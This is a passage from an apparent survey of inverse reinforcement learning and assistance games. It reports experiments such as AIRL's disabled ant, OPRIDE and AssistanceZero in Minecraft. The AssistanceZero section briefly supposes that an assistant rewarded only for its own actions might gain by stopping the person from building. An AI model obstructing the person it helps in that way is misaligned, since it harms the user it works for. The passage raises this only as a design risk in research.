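Without a transition model, the learner has to look for a good policy by trial and error in every round. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) calls this counter-intuitive, because it replaces the fairly easy problem of imitation with a hard problem that must be solved repeatedly. The paper proves that standard algorithms can need on the order of |A|^H interactions with the environment, where |A| is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. In the row of twenty rooms,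 for example, the demonstrations show the way through, but a standard algorithm uses them only to adjust the reward, so its learner still has to get through all twenty rooms by chance.

### Adversarial training and the ant

An algorithm can save computation by keeping a single policy and improving it a little after each change to the reward, without solving any MDP completely.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) introduced a method of this kind, GAIL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the learner's. The learner gets a high reward for steps that the classifier misclassifies as the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the classifier and the learner until the learner visits each state and takes each action about as often as the demonstrator.

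GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the classifier can only guess, so it gives a probability of 0.5 for every step. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, redesigned the classifier to leave a reward behind. In their method, AIRL, the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator is

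D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the learner's current policy, and g and h are neural networks. The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g. If f could be any function of the state and action, it would end up equal to the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. This is the reward that fits any softmax chooser perfectly but fails when the transitions change.

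Fu and colleagues' proof that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that transitions involve no chance. It also requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. On a chessboard where every move goes from a white square to a black one or back, no chain joins the two colours, so the algorithm can't determine how much the demonstrator likes one colour compared with the other. Allowing the demonstrator to stand still would solve this.

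In random environments with 16 states and four actions, AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward g depended only on the state. A policy retrained on this reward after the transitions changed was optimal. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, the retrained policy was only slightly better than random.

The best-known test uses a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The algorithms learned from demonstrations of an intact ant running forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward made the disabled ant turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, with an average score of 130.3. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant did not move the disabled one forwards, and scored −58.8. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

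AIRL's reward therefore transferred well enough to produce a new way of moving, though with only 41% of the score achieved using the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is a little uneven, because AIRL's policy, unlike GAIL's, could train in the new body. But that training was not enough by itself, since an earlier adversarial method also trained a new policy on its recovered reward and scored about −44.

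AIRL can also fail after other changes to the body. In *oIRL* (2020), it scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on a variant called Big Ant. Restricting the reward to states can lower scores even when nothing changes. On Half-Cheetah, another simulated robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only reward.

### Shortening or removing the inner loop

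Swamy and colleagues speed up the search by starting the learner in states the demonstrator visited. In the row of rooms, one version would first learn what to do in the last room, then in the second-last, and so on, so each stage requires only one new decision. The number of interactions per stage then grows as H³|A|²/ε² instead of exponentially.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the guaranteed loss can be as large as εH². Suppose there are 50 steps and two actions, each step's reward is between −1 and 1, and the learner may lose at most 5 of a possible 100 units. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method needs about 6 trillion interactions, while the exponential formula gives about a quadrillion.

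A more practical version, FILTER, can start some episodes from demonstrated states and others from the usual starting states. Swamy and colleagues tested it on five simulated control tasks, with 25 demonstrations for each. On four of them, it found good policies much faster than a strong adversarial method. Despite the paper's title, the learner still does reinforcement learning, but it explores less. The tests scored only the policies, so they don't show whether the recovered rewards were any better.

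The method also requires the ability to place the learner in any chosen state. This is easy in most simulators, but *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical for robots that are hard to reset.

Another approach removes the inner loop by learning long-run values first. Computing Q from a reward means solving the whole MDP, but computing a reward from Q takes one step, since r(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the discounted average value of the next state. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses this in an algorithm called GLADIUS, which needs only a fixed record of states, actions and next states. It alternates between two neural networks:

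- One network learns to predict the average value of the state that follows each action, using the current estimate of Q.
- The other network is the estimate of Q. The algorithm adjusts it to make the recorded choices more likely under the softmax rule, and to satisfy the Bellman equation for one action in each state whose reward is already known.

For the café walker's short path at q = 0.5, the first network should converge to 8, the average of 10 for an open gate and 6 for a closed one. The second should converge to 7. The reward for setting off down the short path is therefore 7 − 8 = −1, which is correct. But the walker has only one action at a closed gate, so someone has to supply the penalty there before the algorithm can compute the other rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also limits the recovered reward to states and actions that the record covers.

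Swamy and colleagues object that, because Q includes the consequences of actions, methods that start from Q use data to learn those consequences and then remove them. They also consider it unclear whether such methods would recover a consistent reward from people who pursue the same goal in environments with different transitions.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) presents a newer method that recovers the reward only at its last stage. In simulated maze and kitchen environments, its rewards led to the best or nearly the best final performance in most settings. For two higher-dimensional tasks, one involving a robotic hand and a pen, the paper tests only whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. This is a weaker test because a policy trained on the reward may find trajectories unlike any in the comparison.

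### Estimating rewards and transitions together

Demonstrations are a poor source of information about transitions, because a good demonstrator avoids bad actions and so rarely shows what they lead to. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) noticed that avoiding an action is evidence about its consequences. For example, a hiker who takes a longer route around a forest probably expects walking through it to be slow.

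The method looks for the reward and transition model that make the record most likely. Each recorded step contributes the probability of the action, π(a | s), times the probability of the outcome, p(s′ | s, a). The transition model affects both factors, because the demonstrator's policy depends on what they expect to happen. The general version has separate transition models for the demonstrator's beliefs and for the true dynamics.

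Herman and colleagues tested the joint method on a grid laid over a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. The reward depended on the brightness of the image, which favoured roads, and on whether the agent was at the goal. The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations to predict behaviour well than two methods that estimated the transitions separately. It also estimated the transitions more accurately, and its learned models made better predictions on a second satellite image.

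This is compatible with the case of the two café walkers, where dislike of mud and distrust of the gate produced identical behaviour, because the grid allows far fewer explanations. All forest squares have the same transition probabilities, and the reward has only two weights. Herman and colleagues also assumed in the test that the demonstrator's beliefs were correct, so they didn't try to separate mistaken beliefs from unusual preferences. The method still solves the MDP in every round.

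Later methods deal with unknown transitions in other ways. Lindner and colleagues' AceIRL explores the environment to learn what the demonstrations don't show. AIRL and GLADIUS use sampled next states instead of a transition model, so they assume that the demonstrator's expectations were correct.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

A single reward estimate can be misleading when many rewards fit the demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a probability for each possible reward. Its method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output the mean and spread of every Q value and how the values vary together. It then converts these outputs into a distribution over rewards in one approximate step, which avoids the inner loop.

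The first test of QVIRL used 100 random grids of 64 squares, each with a random reward. The algorithm received five demonstrations of five steps each, which cover at most 25 squares. The range QVIRL gave for each square's reward was meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and it did for 90.1% of squares. The ranges from AVRIL, an earlier fast method, contained the true value for 52.1% of squares. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, QVIRL's policies averaged 70.8. A much slower method that samples accurately from the possible rewards scored 75.4, and AVRIL scored −22.2.

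Bajgar and colleagues also scored policies by their average return over all the rewards that remained plausible. QVIRL's policy scored 106, and the truly optimal policy scored 64. The optimal policy went through squares that the demonstrations hadn't covered and that are bad under some plausible rewards, so an algorithm with so little data can have good reason to reject it.

QVIRL also works directly from the screen images of two Atari games. After 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, which learns a single Q function, scored 20.0 and 740, and plain copying scored 19.1 and 597. These results show that QVIRL can handle images, but they provide little evidence about whether it recovered the right reward, since copying does almost as well in Pong without learning any reward.

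An algorithm can also use estimates of its uncertainty to choose which demonstrations to request next. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, QVIRL started with one demonstration and then chose the situations from which to request ten more steps. It learned substantially faster this way than when it picked situations at random.

### Choosing where to watch

An algorithm may also be able to choose the environment for the next demonstration. Villin and colleagues tested their method for this in mazes with 49 squares, three of which were goals. The algorithm could request demonstrations in any of 100 mazes with different walls but the same reward. A version that chose the mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with a theoretical guarantee, which first cycles through the mazes, caught up after about 60.

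The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave room to move, a softmax demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another.

Villin and colleagues also used random environments with 20 states and five actions. The algorithms learned from 100 demonstrations and were then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the loss in the worst of these, multiplied by 100. There were two sets of ten training environments, one in which all pairs of environments differed to a similar degree and one in which some pairs differed much more than others.

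| Method | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In new environments, a reward learned in a single environment led to worse performance than copying the demonstrator. This is the opposite of the ant result and fits the theory that one environment leaves too much of the reward undetermined. The reward here had a separate value for every state and action, so AIRL's restriction to states didn't apply. Variety among the training environments mattered more than how the algorithm chose between them, at least when the differences were similar. Active choice didn't help when all the training environments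 provided the same information about the reward.

### Recovering several values and their weights

It can be useful to know how much each of a person's values matters to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulate firefighters who weigh *professionalism* (following good practice) against *proximity* (saving as many lives as possible). Evacuating people from a fierce fire scores well on proximity but can score badly on professionalism, because it endangers the firefighter.

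The method first learns a separate reward for each value from 10,000 comparisons, each specifying how much better one trajectory is than another. It then uses the maximum-entropy loop to find the weights that best explain a particular firefighter's behaviour. For a firefighter with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it found 0.401 and 0.601. It was about as accurate for the other five weightings, and the recovered rewards ranked more than 99% of random pairs of trajectories correctly.

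These weights are so accurate partly because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the algorithm the exact frequencies of the firefighter's actions instead of a sample of demonstrations. An observer could get exact frequencies only from unlimited data. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find the right weights, but not how many demonstrations it needs.

A second simulation uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and drivers who care about fuel, comfort and travel time. One driver gave these values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the algorithm estimated them as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The predicted routes were still almost identical to the driver's, because roads that save time usually also save fuel. The error would matter if the driver switched to a car whose fuel use didn't depend on the road, because the predicted routes would then give too little weight to time.

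### Small worlds and artificial demonstrators

In the largest of these environments where researchers compared the recovered reward with the true one for every state and action, there were 1,200 states. The six-quantity robot mentioned earlier has a million. The ant and the Atari games are much larger, but researchers scored only the resulting policies there, and a policy can do well in a familiar environment even if its reward is wrong. For comparison, Rawat and Rust report that route inference in Google Maps used 110 million trips.

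The demonstrators are also unusually easy to learn from. Villin and colleagues' demonstrators follow the softmax rule with exactly the β that the algorithm assumes. The simulated firefighters' actions depend only on the two values in the model. Fu and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both used reinforcement learning to train their demonstrators on the true reward, so the demonstrations aren't affected by fatigue, forgetfulness or changing goals.

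Researchers can program mistakes into demonstrators, as Steinhardt and Evans did with procrastination, but only mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

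## Simulation experiments on acting with a learned reward

A learned reward is useful only if an agent can act well on it. An agent that must learn both the reward and the consequences of its actions can fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing the right goal ineffectively, and an observer may not be able to tell which. Most experiments avoid this problem by giving the agent either the reward or the consequences and having it learn the other.

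In 2017, Christiano and colleagues brought learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning, using neural networks for both the policy and the learned reward. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also credits this work with the idea of asking people about the pairs on which several reward networks disagree. Later methods mostly keep this design and try to reduce the number of human answers or the amount of practice the agent needs.

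### Practising inside a learned simulator

An agent can save real experience by practising inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what it would observe after each action. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, did this for the video game Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learns from 2,541 hours of recorded play, or about 183 million video frames, in three stages:

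1. A network learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The network also learns to imitate the players and to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks.
3. The agent practises in play that the network imagines. Reinforcement learning improves its policy, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated one.

The agent doesn't play the real game until the test, when it has an hour to find a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 games. It made an iron pickaxe, a late step on the way to a diamond, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated the players. Imagined practice helped more at the harder steps.

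The world model learned most of what it knew from video alone. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. This is promising for robots, because video without recorded actions is much easier to find. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and it sometimes changes objects in the player's inventory for no reason.

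Dreamer 4 used a fixed reward. The recordings included labels for game events, and the agent got a reward when it completed a task such as obtaining a particular item. It was also given a fixed sequence of tasks leading to the diamond. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an agent can learn the consequences of actions from a fixed record, but it isn't evidence about learning what people want. Since the first stage uses no reward, the same simulator could in principle be used later to train an agent on a reward learned from people, as in reward-free exploration. But that agent could exploit mistakes in the simulator as well as mistakes in the reward, and Hafner and colleagues didn't test the simulator with a learned reward.

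Generating experience from a world model indiscriminately can make learning inefficient, according to *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025). Its method instead selects which imagined situations the agent trains on.

### Planning with uncertainty about both

In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study an agent that starts with no data and learns the reward and the transition model together. The agent trains several networks each for the reward, the transitions and the long-run value Q, and it treats a quantity as uncertain where the networks for it disagree.

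At every step, the agent imagines 512 sequences of k actions, where k is 7 or 11, and gives each one the score

Σ γ^t [ r + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ ] + γ^k [ Q + λ₃u₃ ].

The sum runs over the k steps. Here r and Q are average predictions, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the disagreements about reward, transitions and value. The agent adjusts the weights λ automatically. It keeps the 64 best sequences, generates similar ones, and repeats this process six times. It then takes the first action of the resulting plan and plans again. This method applies optimism under uncertainty to both learning problems. A newcomer using this score would try the short path to the café if they were unsure how often the gate was closed or whether they would enjoy the walk.

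Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with a million steps of experience for each. The number of comparisons allowed ranged from 500 for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer. A program made the comparisons using the true reward. The table gives success rates averaged over all of training, so methods that learn faster score higher.

| Method | Ten tasks | Opening a drawer | Hammering |
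|---|---|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% | 77.7% | 29.9% |
| Model-based planning without the uncertainty terms | 62.6% | 43.7% | 14.8% |
| MRN, model-free | 61.6% | 38.1% | 7.5% |
| RUNE, model-free | 60.8% | 35.9% | 4.6% |

Having a transition model made little difference by itself, since plain model-based planning was only one or two points better than the model-free methods. Most of the gain came from using uncertainty to decide what to try and what to ask.

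Nabail and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The average fell to 69.8% without uncertainty about transitions, 74.3% without uncertainty about value, and 75.5% without uncertainty about reward. The full agent chose its comparisons optimistically, favouring pairs with a high predicted preference and a lot of disagreement about that prediction. Without this optimism, the average fell to 69.3%. Results varied considerably between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The larger ones suggest that uncertainty about consequences was most useful for choosing actions, and that uncertainty about the reward was most useful for choosing comparisons.

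Reversing the uncertainty terms after training, so that the agent avoids uncertainty, lowered success on all four tasks tested. Success at opening a drawer fell from 77.7% to 30.8%. Pessimism has good theoretical guarantees when the uncertainty estimates are accurate, but here the disagreement between networks seems to have been a poor measure of risk.

When the agent had to work from images, UBP2 also did worse than model-free methods on one of two tasks. Nabail and colleagues chose the planning length separately for each task, and the choice can matter a lot. On a task that involves sweeping an object into a hole, planning 11 steps ahead instead of 7 lowered the success rate from 36.4% to 15.0%. At ten seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 28 hours, and a person can get tired, unlike the program that answered them in the experiments.

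### Ten comparisons on recorded data

OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues' method, needs far fewer answers because it starts with a record of behaviour. For each robot-arm task, the record contains 1,000 trajectories without rewards. Fifty come from a noisy version of a competent program, and the rest from a version that acts at random 80% of the time. The learner can't collect more experience and is limited to ten comparison queries.

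The method trains two reward networks and computes a value function for each. It then asks for a comparison between the two trajectories whose difference in value the functions disagree about most. If one function values trajectory A 5 higher than B and the other values B 3 higher than A, their disagreement is 8, and the answer will be strong evidence against one of them. Yang and colleagues use values instead of rewards because some uncertainty about rewards doesn't matter. If two actions both lead to dead ends and a much better action is available, there is little point in asking which dead end is less unpleasant.

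OPRIDE also reduces the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps where the value estimates vary most, so that an overestimated reward has less influence on earlier decisions.

With ten comparisons, OPRIDE's normalised scores average 61.3 over the 24 robot-arm tasks in the full results. Three earlier methods average 52.5, 35.6 and 32.9 with the same number of comparisons. The margin is smaller in six simulated mazes, where OPRIDE averages 56.8 and the best alternative 52.8. None of these methods learns an explicit transition model, so these results don't show whether one would help.

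Ten yes-or-no answers contain very little information, so much of the performance must come from the record. Yang and colleagues tested this on seven tasks by training the same algorithm on deliberately useless rewards. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Reward | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|
| OPRIDE, ten comparisons | 60.2 |
| IDRL, ten comparisons | 45.7 |
| Zero for everything | 36.7 |
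| Random numbers | 36.2 |
| Preference Transformer, ten comparisons | 26.9 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 17.8 |
| OPRL, ten comparisons | 12.2 |

An algorithm that learns from a fixed record stays close to the behaviour in it, so it can do fairly well with no reward information. Two of the earlier methods did worse than training on a reward of zero, so a reward learned from too few answers can be worse than none. OPRIDE's answers were clearly useful on average, but on one pushing task it scored 59.1, compared with 57.5 for the zero reward. The baselines need some caution, because elsewhere the paper gives a score of only 1.2 for copying the record on that task, and training on a zero reward should produce much the same behaviour.

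More comparisons helped on some tasks. Increasing the number from 10 to 20 raised the hammering score from 50.3 to 75.9, but increasing it to 100 raised the score only to 79.9. Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss that is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the record grows and one that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Extra comparisons therefore can't make up for a poor record.

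OPRIDE also did well with comparisons made by real people. Fifteen evaluators each made 50 comparisons per game in five Atari games, for a total of 750 per game. OPRIDE scored 256.7 in Breakout and 17.8 in Pong, while the best alternatives scored 153.7 and 15.3. These games have an obvious aim, so the evaluators had little reason to disagree about what counted as good play.

### A building game with a hidden goal

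Earlier experiments with assistance games, in which the agent must help before it knows the goal, mostly used small grids with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game. In this game, unlike the repeated games for which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved guarantees, actions have lasting consequences, because a misplaced block stays until someone removes it.

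A person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, using ten block types, one of which is air. The person can see the finished design, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Placing or removing a block gives both players a reward of 1 if it brings the house closer to the design and −1 if it takes the house further away. There are more than 10^400 possible designs, but the game uses houses that people designed, which have regular features such as walls and roofs. The assistant can sometimes help while knowing little about the design, for example by digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it.

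Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants alongside a fixed program that imitated human players. They started with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the design, but built 0% of the house when the design was hidden.

This likely happened because the reward was very noisy. Suppose a block has a 60% chance of being right. Placing it gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but the assistant loses a point 40% of the time. The shared reward also changes with everything the person does. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stop building. Once it stops, it gets almost no experience of building well.

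Laidlaw and colleagues tried several ways to help the assistant. Removing the network's memory raised the assistant's share to 2.2%, and rewarding it only for its own actions raised the share to 3.5%. An extra training signal for choosing the right type of block raised the share to 7.2%. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions changes the objective in a potentially dangerous way, because the assistant may then benefit from stopping the person from placing blocks.

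They then developed AssistanceZero, based on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of each move from the rules. An assistant can't do this, because it doesn't know the design or what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game. It outputs a probability for every block type at every location in the design, and a probability for each action the person might take next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the reward still to come.
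2. A tree search tries out an action for the assistant, draws a likely response from the predicted human actions, and calculates the new arrangement of blocks. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible designs.
3. The search repeats this 100 times from the current position, spending more time on promising actions. The assistant then picks an action, favouring those the search tried most often.
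4. After a batch of play, training adjusts the network to predict the real design, the person's actions, the total reward and the search's choices.

If the network predicts a stone block at some location with probability 0.8 and air with probability 0.2, the search assigns a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to placing stone there. PPO would have to estimate this average from many separate gains and losses.

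Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with designs that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with all the aids | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person did about a fifth less building and still ended up with more of the house.

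### Does separating prediction from action explain the gain?

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO failed because it had to learn both what the goal was and how to act on it from one noisy signal. Their other experiments partly support this. Adding a goal-prediction task to the best version of PPO lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%, so learning to predict the goal did not help when the policy still learned from the noisy reward. AssistanceZero's predictions also depend on remembering what the person has done. In a smaller test, removing its memory reduced the assistant's share from 25.2% to about zero.

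The search seems to help mainly during training. Once trained, AssistanceZero did just as well without it, building 27.3% of the house when the network alone chose its actions. Its advantage over PPO therefore did not come only from extra computation during the test.

AssistanceZero differs from PPO in several ways at once, and no experiment isolates the effect of separating prediction from action selection. A more direct test would train PPO on the average reward over the predicted designs instead of the actual reward. If that closed most of the gap between PPO and AssistanceZero, the search would be less important than the predictions.

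The experiment shows that AssistanceZero learned to help where PPO with these settings did not, but not that it learns from less experience. Based on its training settings, AssistanceZero used about 8.2 million steps of play, compared with 4.9 million for the PPO assistant. It also ran 100 simulations at each step, or about 800 million in total.

Two features of the training made the problem easier than it would be in a home. The search calculated each action's effect from the game's rules, so the assistant had to learn the person's goal and behaviour but not the physical consequences of building. The network also learned to predict designs by comparing its guesses with the correct ones, and while a game can supply millions of correct designs, nobody has equivalent data on what each person wants.

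### Which model of the person to train with

An assistant trained with a simulated person may be useless to a real person. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight models of human behavior, using 18 recorded games played by five people. In half of the games, the person built alone, and in the other half, an experienced player helped without seeing the design.

Two models had learned to build as much of the house as possible. One used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates the softmax choice rule, and the other used AlphaZero. Three models imitated the recorded players, each trained on a different selection of the games. The last three, called piKL, combined these imitation models with a tree search that looked for higher rewards but favoured actions a person would likely take.

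The table compares four of the models with the people. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicted people's actions when they built alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Assuming natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically gave it a probability of about one in 200,000. Much of the theory of reward inference relies on the softmax rule, and this result is a serious failure for a near-optimal version of that rule, although a version with a lower β might have done better.

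The imitation model was best at predicting single actions, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding the search corrected this with little loss of accuracy. The close match to people's speed is partly by design, because Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the balance between imitation and reward with that speed in mind. Assistants trained with piKL models generally worked best when paired with the other human models, while those trained with the reward-maximising models worked worst. This result depends less on that adjustment.

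People's past actions also helped to predict their next ones. An imitation model without memory had a cross-entropy of 2.13, compared with 1.89 for the model with memory. The standard theory assumes that a person's choice depends only on the goal and the current state, so it misses part of how people build here.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model based on all the games to train their final assistant, which built 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. They compared it with an assistant trained by imitation, in roughly the way developers first train chatbots. The imitation-trained assistant learned to predict building actions from 10,000 simulated games, then to copy the experienced helper. Even after a search over 540 combinations of settings, it built only 2.9% of the house. But it had only nine recorded games of the helper to learn from, so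 this is weak evidence about what imitation could achieve with plenty of expert data.

### Building with real people

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order of the four conditions varied between participants to balance the effect of practice, and nobody knew which assistant they had.

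On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 on either side of these averages, so the ranking is fairly clear despite the small sample. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone.

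They were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. A removed block is evidence about the design, and the network had learned that walls usually have the same height all the way along.

### Learning to infer goals without being told them

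AssistanceZero needs the correct goal for every training game. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model to infer goals from people's actions alone. The model proposes several goals, g₁, g₂ and so on, and gives each one a probability qᵢ. Its training reward is

Σ qᵢ [ log P(actions | gᵢ) + log P(gᵢ) ] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The first term favours goals that would make the observed actions likely, and the second favours goals that are plausible in advance. The last term discourages the model from settling on one goal too early. For a given list of goals, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. In the earlier example of a person opening the left cupboard, the best answer would give coffee a probability of 87%. After training, the model produces its estimate in one pass, without working through the calculation for each goal.

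The designer still has to specify P(actions | g), the probability of a person's actions given their goal g. Zhang and colleagues use a planning program for this in a small grid world and a language model in simulated homes. They also use the language model to judge which goals are plausible. Otherwise the system could infer that the person wants every object in the house, which would explain almost anything they picked up. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that some such assumption is unavoidable, and here it comes from the language model's common sense.

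A separate planner uses the inferred goals to decide how to help. In the simulated homes, a small language model with this planner reduced the time taken by 2.3% before training and by 19.1% afterwards. Since the planner didn't change, the improvement came from better goal inference. Considering only one goal at a time cut this reduction to 10.3%, and removing the last term of the training reward cut it to 5.2%. Much larger general models had mixed results. Gemini 3 Flash reduced the time by 17.7% in the homes but not at all in the grid world, where its guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up.

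These results support keeping goal inference separate from planning, but they don't answer the question raised by AssistanceZero, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare their system with one that learns to infer and act together. The helper also did not have to learn how the household worked.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who each completed four household tasks in the simulator. The trained model saved 19.7% of their time, with a standard error of 6.3 points, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training. Gemini 3 Flash saved 23.4%, which was not significantly different from the trained model's result. As in the building study, the researchers assigned the goals, so neither assistant had to infer goals that people had chosen themselves.

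## Studies of how people plan and judge outcomes

Reward inference assumes a link between what people want and what they do or say, and only experiments with people can show whether that assumption is right. Predicting people's actions better is not enough to confirm it, because many rewards can fit the same behaviour.

### How people infer each other's goals

People constantly work out what others are trying to do. One theory, called *inverse planning*, is that they imagine how someone with each possible goal would act, then use Bayes' rule to find the goal that best explains what they saw. The robot in the coffee and tea example made the same calculation.

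Cognitive scientists at MIT tested this theory in 2009. In the first of three experiments, 16 people watched 99 animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens. Each animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which route the same alien would take from a new starting point.

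The researchers compared these judgements with four models, which all assumed that the alien usually, but not always, took efficient steps towards its goal. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the model assumes about the alien | Goal so far | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
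| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Inverse planning matched people's judgements closely, but the best version differed between tasks. The model with one fixed goal, which is what most inverse reinforcement learning assumes, did worst in all three tasks. Under that model, a detour could only be a mistake, while people often concluded that the alien had changed its mind or wanted to stop somewhere. In the first experiment, a rule that used only the latest move did almost as well as the best model. The two differed mainly when the latest move was ambiguous and people relied on the alien's earlier moves.

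These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not whether the observers were right. On one path, the alien walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it that was on the shortest route to goal B. People and the best model therefore both rated B as unlikely, but the researchers had drawn the path to end at B. A robot that interprets behaviour as people do may be easier to work with, but it will also make the same mistakes.

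### Mistaken beliefs about consequences

Someone who acts strangely may want something unusual, or may be wrong about what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study the second possibility. They still model choices with the softmax rule, but compute its Q values from the transition model the person believes in, which may differ from the true one. Beliefs can't be told apart from rewards using behaviour alone, so they first watch the person do tasks whose reward is known. They then look for the beliefs that would make the person's actions nearly optimal.

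Inferring what people believe their actions do requires observing them on several tasks. If someone is only ever trying to reach one spot, the belief that every action leads straight there would explain anything they do. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to fit behaviour aimed at different goals, which rules out this explanation.

Twelve people played the game Lunar Lander in the human test. The landing site could be in any of nine places, and each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. Without help, they often crashed, as if they were underestimating gravity. Reddy and colleagues compared 100 random versions of the game's physics and found that the game's speed mattered most. People's actions made more sense for a slower game than for the real one.

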